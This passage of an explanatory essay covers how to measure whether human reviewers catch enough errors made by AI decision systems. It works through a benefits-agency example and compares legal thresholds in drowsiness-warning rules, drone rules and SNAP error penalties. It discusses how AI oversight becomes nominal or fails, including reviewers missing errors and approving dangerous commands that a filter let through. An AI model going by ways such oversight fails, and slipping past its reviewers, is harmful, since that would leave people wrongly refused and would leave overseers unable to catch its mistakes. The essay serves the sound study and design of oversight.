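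4. Measure e. Auditors should check a random sample of the AI's decisions as they stood before any person changed them. Successful appeals are a poor substitute, because some people who are wrongly refused never appeal. The audit should also report the error rate for separate groups of claimants, since an average could hide a group that the AI refuses far too often.

5. Solve for the miss rate. If h is uncertain, the agency should assume it is 1 until it has evidence for a lower value. If half of the people affected won an appeal before they lost any money, h would be 0.5 and the limit would double to 20%.

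6. Check that people can reach it. A slide presentation by the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of HSE, lists sources of data on human error, from a site's own records to unsupported published figures. An agency should likewise prefer a trial with its own reviewers to a number from another field. The 10% that HSE considers typical for plant operators is probably too optimistic for reviewers, who have no alarm to alert them to a wrongful refusal.

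7. Cap false alarms. Suppose 60,000 of the system's decisions are refusals, of which 57,000 are correct. Reviewers with a false alarm rate of 5% would overturn 2,850 correct refusals and pay people who do not qualify. Missing only 10% of errors at that rate takes a d′ of about 2.9, the same as the knee clinicians. If the agency wanted to overturn no more than 570 correct refusals (1%), its reviewers would need a d′ of about 3.6, which is higher than the Swedish radiologists reached with the help of AI. The agency could instead let reviewers send doubtful cases to a specialist, so that a false alarm costs time but not money.

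8. Choose the test. Reviewers who catch all of 29 seeded refusals have shown with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10%, provided the seeded cases resemble real ones. The test should cover the whole arrangement, including both reviewers if there are two. If each reviewer sees too few errors for a reliable score, as many mammogram readers do, the agency could hold the whole team to the limit and use individual scores only to decide who needs help.

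9. Set the response to failure in advance. Like the disability programme, the agency could have both a target and a minimum. If its target were a 5% miss rate, a result of 8% would lead to an investigation and perhaps more training. A result above 10% would stop the system from refusing anyone until the reviewers passed a new test. The agency would also need to reopen refusals made since the last successful test, because suspending the system does nothing for people it has already turned down.

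10. Set a review date. HSE reviews its decisions to find out whether controls worked as intended and whether new knowledge or technology justifies a higher standard. An AI system also needs a review whenever its model or workload changes. If the agency expands the system to 400,000 decisions a year and keeps T at 300, the tolerable miss rate falls to 5%. Reviewers' skills can change too. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it, so an old test result becomes less reliable even if the software stays the same.

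### When the error rate is uncertain

The tolerable miss rate is inversely proportional to e, so if the agency's estimate of e is too low by a factor of three, its limit is three times too lenient:

| AI's true error rate | Wrongful refusals a year | Tolerable miss rate | Refusals that stand if reviewers miss 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 30% | 100 |
| 1.5% | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |
| 4.5% | 9,000 | 3.3% | 900 |

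A small audit can leave the tolerable miss rate very uncertain. If auditors check 400 decisions and find six wrongful refusals, their best estimate is 1.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.55% to 3.2%, so the tolerable miss rate could be from about 5% to 27%. If they check 4,000 decisions and find 60, the range for the tolerable miss rate narrows to about 8% to 13%. The larger audit costs more, but it might save the agency from hiring reviewers it doesn't need.

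Until it has a better estimate, the agency should use the highest plausible error rate. It may then spend too much on review, but if it plans for a low rate and the true rate is high, hundreds more people will go without money they are owed.

The agency cannot work out how much human review it needs from an error rate alone, even an exact one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but 29.6% of the second's. This may be because the second system's errors were easier to single out for review.

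### When people cannot reach the required rate

At an error rate of 4.5%, reviewers could be allowed to miss only one wrongful refusal in 30. Few people in the experiments and workplaces described earlier came close to that, and more training is unlikely to close such a large gap. Gaube and colleagues list what to do when meaningful oversight is not achievable among the field's open problems. The agency has some options, because it can change the other terms in the formula.

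The most direct option is to reduce e. Besides improving the model, the agency could add an automated check that compares each refusal with tax and employment records. If the check caught 70% of the 9,000 wrongful refusals, 2,700 would reach the reviewers, who could then miss about 11% of them. But the wrongful refusals that the check missed would probably be harder for people to spot too, as were the dangerous commands that Anthropic's filter allowed, so the agency would have to test its reviewers on those refusals.

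The agency could also reduce h by making errors less harmful. If it kept paying existing claimants until a caseworker had heard their objections, and this prevented harm in half of the cases, the limit would rise from 3.3% to 6.7%. Some of that money would go to people who turned out not to qualify, so the agency would bear the cost of the AI's mistakes instead of claimants.

A more drastic change is to take refusals away from the AI. The system could approve straightforward claims and send the rest to caseworkers, who would decide from the documents without seeing a recommendation. Caseworkers would also make mistakes, and having them decide about 60,000 claims might cancel much of the saving that led the agency to buy the system.

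Industries have changed or abandoned processes that people could not control well enough. Glazes containing raw lead once poisoned many British pottery workers. The industry developed glazes that release much less lead, and the law now bans the old kind, so safety no longer depends mainly on careful handling. HSE describes a complete ban on making or using 2-naphthylamine, which causes cancer and is very hard to contain. An AI system should likewise stay out of service if its errors do serious harm and no affordable arrangement brings them within the limit.

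The remaining option is to raise T. This can be legitimate if the system brings large benefits, such as paying most claimants weeks earlier, but the public body that chose T should make the change openly and explain who will bear the additional harm. An agency that officially keeps the old limit but assigns reviewers who cannot meet it leaves claimants unprotected. It also puts the reviewers in a position to be blamed, a danger that Gaube and colleagues describe for overseers who have responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

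## Should the law require a measured detection rate?

The benefits agency in the worked example could calculate a tolerable miss rate and test its reviewers against it, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not expressly require it to do either. Lawmakers and regulators have already put comparable numbers into rules on drowsy drivers, drones and food aid. Their experience supports a legal duty to measure oversight more clearly than it supports any single figure.

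### The case for a number

Putting a person nominally in charge costs little and can bring legal advantages. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the practice to greenwashing. It notes that EU data protection law gives certain rights only to people affected by decisions made "solely" by automated means. A company that adds a reviewer may therefore avoid some duties even if the reviewer changes nothing, although the SCHUFA ruling has made this harder. The reviewer can also make decisions worse. The paper cites a survey of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Where the AI was better than the people, adding a person reduced performance.

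Nominal oversight also shifts blame. Green, quoted by Wilson and colleagues, argues that oversight policies allow agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". In Anthropic's study, 86% of the testers approved a dangerous command, yet a programmer who does so looks careless. If employers had to measure how often their reviewers catch each kind of error, they would find it harder to blame one person for a mistake that most colleagues would also have made.

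Without a test, authorities have little to enforce. In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it chose the best one possible. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, similarly observes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that an authority can see whether a company assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether that person could really have overturned a wrong output.

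Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and testing people only if the results are unclear. This would save money, but it would miss organisations whose paperwork is in order but whose overseers catch few errors. It would be better to base the decision to test on how serious the possible harm is. Langer and colleagues also acknowledge that it often takes several studies to establish reliably what improves oversight, such as which explanations help. A legal test could address the narrower question of whether a particular group of overseers catches enough of a particular system's errors.

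### A minimum for drowsiness warnings

EU law already sets a minimum detection rate for a system that monitors people. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires vehicle manufacturers to show that their warning systems detect when a driver becomes drowsy. Manufacturers test each system on at least ten people, who usually rate their sleepiness about every five minutes on a scale from 1 to 9. The system has to warn drivers who reach level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake".

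In a driving simulator, the system passes if its average sensitivity is above 40% or if the lower bound of a 90% confidence interval is above 20%. Under the Regulation's interpretation, the second condition means that 95% of participants have a sensitivity above 20%. On an open road, the thresholds are 35% and 17.5%.

A system that misses 59% of drowsy episodes can therefore be legal. The Commission wanted a level that was "realistic and attainable", because the technology was still immature and drowsiness affects people differently. It did not base the level on the number of crashes that the warnings should prevent. The Regulation also sets no numerical limit on false alarms, and a system that warned constantly would have perfect sensitivity. Because the test is small, a worse system could pass by chance. If each of ten participants becomes drowsy once, a system with a true sensitivity of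 30% has a 15% chance of detecting at least five episodes and passing.

The test procedure is stricter than the threshold. Manufacturers may not discard valid results they dislike, and the minimum of ten participants may not include anyone who helped develop the system. The technical service that checks the results can examine the raw data and repeat parts of the analysis. Under a companion rule on distraction warnings, the European Commission allows a retest with a different form of distracted behaviour, because interpreting what people do always involves some uncertainty.

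### What drone operators have to detect

Drone rules are closer to AI oversight because they cover what an operator can detect with equipment. Operators classify airspace by the risk of meeting other aircraft. ULC's *TMPR ARC b*, a form from Poland's aviation authority, covers flights beyond the pilot's sight in ARC-b, a fairly low-risk class. The operator's plan should make it possible to detect about 50% of all aircraft in the airspace the operator has to watch. PilotAware (2025), a company that sells detection equipment, gives 90% for the riskier class ARC-c.

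The Polish form adds that the 50% assumes no failures or errors, so operators may detect fewer aircraft in practice. A detection rate for AI overseers would be of little use if it made the same assumption, because it has to account for failures such as inattention and misplaced trust.

### Food aid and the 6% threshold

SNAP, the US food assistance programme, has a number with much larger consequences. Auditors check a sample of households that receive benefits in each state. They add the overpayments to the underpayments and divide by total benefits to get the payment error rate. The federal government has always paid for the benefits in full, but a 2025 law requires states with high error rates to contribute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026):

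| Payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The charges begin in October 2027 under current law, and most states would have to pay if their 2025 error rates did not improve. The start may be delayed. Henderson (2026), in *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years*, reports that congressional negotiators agreed in December on a bill that would postpone the charges by two years, but Congress had not yet passed it.

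The steps create odd incentives. A state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year would pay nothing at an error rate of 5.99% and $100 million at 6%. States with error rates of 13.33% or more in 2025 or 2026 start paying later, so a state at 13% could have delayed payment by making more mistakes.

Chance also affects whether a state is charged, because its error rate is estimated from a sample. The Hamilton Project's *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* explains that an older set of SNAP penalties, still in force, allows for sampling error. A state faces those penalties only if the lower bound of its confidence interval exceeds 105% of the national error rate two years in a row. The new charge depends on the estimate itself, so a state whose true rate is exactly at the 6% threshold has a roughly even chance of crossing it in any year.

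A law that limits miss rates in AI oversight would have to say who has the burden of proof when the measured rate is uncertain. Suppose the limit is 10% and a group of overseers misses 5 of 29 seeded errors. Their estimated miss rate is 17%, but the true rate could be from about 6% to 36%. Because that range includes 10%, the deployer would fail if it had to prove that its overseers meet the limit, but would escape a penalty if the authority had to prove that they exceed it. Putting the burden on the deployer makes sense before a system starts work, because the public should not bear the risk of an unproven safeguard. For fines, it is fairer to put the burden on the authority.

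### Limiting the errors that remain

The SNAP threshold applies to errors that remain after all checks, and it doesn't specify how many of them reviewers must catch. States can therefore choose between better training, better software and more review. The November 2026 simulation of SNAP error checks shows why this freedom is useful. It covers 27 jurisdictions that start at or above 6%. In one approach, reviewers check only the discrepancies that an AI flags. In another, they also search for errors in cases without a flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* varies the share of correctly flagged errors that reviewers manage to fix:

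| Flagged errors that reviewers fix | Jurisdictions below 6%, AI flags only | Jurisdictions below 6%, flags and further search |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

Poor reviewers with the further search bring more jurisdictions below the threshold than perfect reviewers without it. A law that required reviewers to fix 80% of flagged errors would push states to improve that one step, even where searching more cases would achieve more. In the simulation, the review needed to get below 6% would also generally cost far less than even the smallest charge, so the threshold gives states a strong reason to pay for it.

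These results depend on assumed success rates for both the AI and the reviewers, because nobody has measured them on real SNAP files. The simulation also starts from error rates a few percentage points below the official ones, which makes the threshold easier to reach.

If an AI is accurate enough, an organisation can meet a limit on remaining errors with an overseer who catches nothing. That overseer would be no help if the AI broke down, as it did in the heart-sound experiment. This weakness matters less in SNAP, but where oversight is supposed to protect people against rare but serious failures, the law would need to limit the miss rate as well.

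### Gaming the score

Organisations that measure their own performance can cheat. The Department of Justice's *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million* describes how a consultant trained Virginia's SNAP auditors to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct and, if they could not, to find a reason to drop the case from the sample. The auditors objected, and a manager pressured and intimidated them. Virginia used these methods from 2010 to 2015 and collected federal bonuses for three of those years.

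Other states used the same consultant. By August 2021, the government had reached nine settlements and recovered more than $67 million, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2021). The advocacy group FGA (2025) notes that the government could not report a national error rate for 2015 and 2016 because of data quality problems.

Seeded errors are harder to manipulate in this way because the tester records the right answer before the overseer decides, so nobody can later reclassify a miss as correct. A manager could still choose easy errors or warn the overseers, so outsiders should select the cases and, as at airports, repeat some of the tests.

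An organisation can also improve its score without cheating but in ways that harm other people. The SNAP sample includes only households that receive benefits, so wrongly refusing a family does not raise the payment error rate. The advocacy group FRAC (2026) points out that the rate also leaves out barriers to applying and delays in processing. AEI's *Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach*, which defends the new charge, reports that states have begun to tighten their eligibility checks.

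*State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (Corinth, 2026) examines the concern that states are cutting off eligible households to protect themselves from the cost-sharing charge. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026. It is unclear how much of that drop the charge caused, because the 2025 law also extended work requirements. But the charge does give states an incentive to cut off eligible households, and a limit on misses alone would likewise encourage overseers to reject correct outputs.

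### Decisions without a right answer

Langer and colleagues point out that an AI system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so there may be no agreed answer to score an overseer against. Many discretionary decisions, such as how much support a disabled person needs, raise the same difficulty.

The law could limit the test to errors that people agree are errors. A recruiter should notice that the AI has misread a foreign degree, whatever definition of fairness the company uses. For discretionary decisions, testers could insert only outputs that every member of an expert panel considers wrong. Close cases would stay unmeasured, and overseers might neglect them to focus on the kinds of error that are tested. This is a good reason to keep other safeguards for close cases, but it does not justify leaving obvious mistakes unmeasured.

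Baum and Laux (2026) note more broadly in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that any threshold for effective oversight is hard to set because there is no ground truth for "safe enough". They are right that measurement alone cannot produce a limit. But organisations that rely on overseers already assume some miss rate, and a legal number at least gives the public a chance to dispute it.

### Different workplaces and small firms

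A detection rate from one workplace may not hold in another. Langer and colleagues contrast supervisors of autonomous vehicles, who may have to stay alert for long periods, with overseers of hiring or lending, who may need training in ethical reasoning. Requiring the same detection rate of both groups would make little sense. The drowsiness rules suggest a partial solution, since they tie the threshold to a test method and adjust it when conditions change. A sector regulator could similarly prescribe how to measure misses and set different limits for different tasks.

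Testing could be a heavy burden for a small firm. The shortest test for a 10% limit has 29 seeded errors. If these make up 2.9% of the outputs, each overseer must check 1,000 outputs, which takes 50 hours at three minutes each. A lender with two overseers would need 100 hours for one round of tests, plus the cost of preparing the cases. Providers could reduce this work by preparing shared test cases and running the full test with overseers from several customers. Each customer would then need only a shorter local check, although that check would detect only large differences from the main result.

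Vague rules also burden firms. Langer and colleagues expect uncertainty about compliance to be hardest on small businesses that cannot afford a compliance department, and they think it could discourage some from using AI. With a standard test, such a firm would at least know what it has to do.

### Rights, dignity and working relationships

An average can hide a serious violation of some people's rights. Suppose the benefits agency's reviewers miss 300 of 3,000 wrongful refusals, exactly the 10% limit. If 300 of those 3,000 refusals concern disabled applicants and the reviewers miss 120 of them, the miss rate is 40% for disabled applicants and under 7% for everyone else. Separate limits for each group would reveal this difference. Another model is the second drowsiness criterion, which the Commission prefers to the average because it protects nearly all drivers, including those whose drowsiness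 is harder to detect.

Separate limits do not fully answer the objection, because a person whose claim the agency wrongly refused has suffered an injustice even if the miss rate for their group was 2%. The law should therefore treat the number as a minimum standard for the organisation and never as a defence against an individual's legal claim.

People also want human involvement for reasons other than catching errors. A claimant may want someone to listen to them, explain the decision and answer for it. Baum and Laux distinguish a person whose contribution is necessary for a decision from an overseer who monitors the process and can intervene. They associate the first role with EU data protection law and the second with Article 14. They add that someone who has to approve every decision may still provide no real oversight. A detection rate suits the second role because Article 14 defines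 the purpose of oversight as reducing risk. The rate does not measure whether a claimant received a hearing, so legislators should not accept a good score as a reason to remove the right to appeal.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends on the relationships that professionals using a system have with each other, its developers and the people it affects. Banks objects to treating oversight as a skill that one person can apply anywhere. For example, an AI that sounds certain may discourage a doctor from asking a colleague for advice, and professionals who stop consulting each other may gradually lose the expertise they need to challenge the AI.

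This is a strong argument against testing overseers alone at a screen. Such a test would miss the benefit of discussing difficult cases with colleagues, and it would not reveal if a new tool had ended those discussions. A test of the whole team under ordinary conditions would reflect both effects, though it would not explain them. Holding the organisation, rather than each overseer, to the detection rate would also give people less reason to hide their doubts from colleagues.

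### Where the number could sit

The existing rules put their numbers in different kinds of document, and this affects who chooses them and how easily they can change:

| Instrument | Example | Who chooses the number | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 6% error threshold in SNAP | Legislators | New law |
| Delegated act | 40% sensitivity for drowsiness warnings | European Commission | New delegated act |
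| Technical standard | Thresholds for drones' detection equipment | Standards committee | New edition |
| Sector guidance | About 50% detection for drones in ARC-b | Regulator | New guidance |
| Provider's declaration | Accuracy figures under Article 15 of the AI Act | Provider | New declaration |

Setting the detection rate in a statute gives it the most democratic authority, but legislators can be slow to correct a mistake. They also tend to choose one figure for everyone, which would suit the AI Act poorly.

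A delegated act is easier to update. The Commission can adopt one only where the underlying law gives it the power, as the EU's vehicle safety regulation does for drowsiness warnings. Article 14 contains no such power, so legislators would probably have to add one.

Drone regulation divides safety requirements among several documents. The UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* repeats the legal requirement that drone operations be as safe as crewed aviation. More detailed documents help operators apply this goal. In the EU, EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) sets out a risk assessment method as an acceptable means of compliance, but operators may use another method if they can show that it meets the law. *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* contains performance thresholds for detect and avoid equipment.

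AI oversight could follow the same pattern. The statute would set the burden of proof and require organisations to measure misses and false alarms and publish the results. A harmonised standard would describe the test, and sector regulators would set the limits. Hospitals and banks could then have different limits but use the same definition of a miss. The main danger is that standards committees would end up deciding how much harm is tolerable.

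The law could require a declared rate sooner than a common limit, because nobody would have to agree on what the limit should be. The provider would state how many errors trained overseers miss, how often they override correct outputs, and under what conditions. It would then have to meet those figures whenever an authority repeated the test. Some providers might declare poor figures to be safe, but hospitals could compare the figures before buying. A declaration would not be enough for the most serious harms, because patients do not choose the hospital's software and may never see the figures.

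Outside the EU, rules on automated decisions also tend to describe the person's role without requiring a measured detection rate. The test in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". The Act contains no detection rate, but ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful and could add one there. Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a person to make the final decision where the effects on people are greatest, but it doesn't specify how many errors that person has to catch.

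### Provider or deployer

Article 14 addresses providers, while Article 26 makes deployers responsible for the human overseers. A law requiring a detection rate would have to connect these duties, and the best way to divide responsibility is by who controls the test conditions.

Suppose a provider declares that trained doctors who review 20 insulin doses an hour miss no more than 10% of the wrong ones. If an authority repeats the test at that pace and finds a miss rate of 30%, the provider should be liable because its design or its claim was faulty. If a hospital makes its doctors review 60 doses an hour and they miss 30%, the hospital should be liable. Neither should be able to blame a doctor who worked as instructed.

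Someone who suffers harm would still need a way to claim compensation. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, and Bauer notes that it has no successor. A revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026, gives claimants access to evidence. It also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A declared miss rate would help a claimant show that the product performed worse than promised. But the directive covers injury and damage to property or data, so it would help a patient who received the wrong dose more than a loan applicant whom a bank wrongly rejected.

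Bauer expects that, until the high-risk rules apply, contracts will settle whether a human safeguard is real. A provider could promise to pay the deployer a fixed sum if the safeguard fails. Only a provider with confidence in its overseers could afford to make that promise. But courts may refuse to enforce a sum far above the actual loss, and a small provider may not have the money to pay what it promised.

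Deployers also need to watch for problems that no single overseer can see. When the person making a decision is also the only one available to check the AI, Baum and Laux recommend adding an independent overseer who reviews patterns across many decisions. A hospital that ignored a rising miss rate in these reviews could then be liable even if each of its doctors had passed the test.
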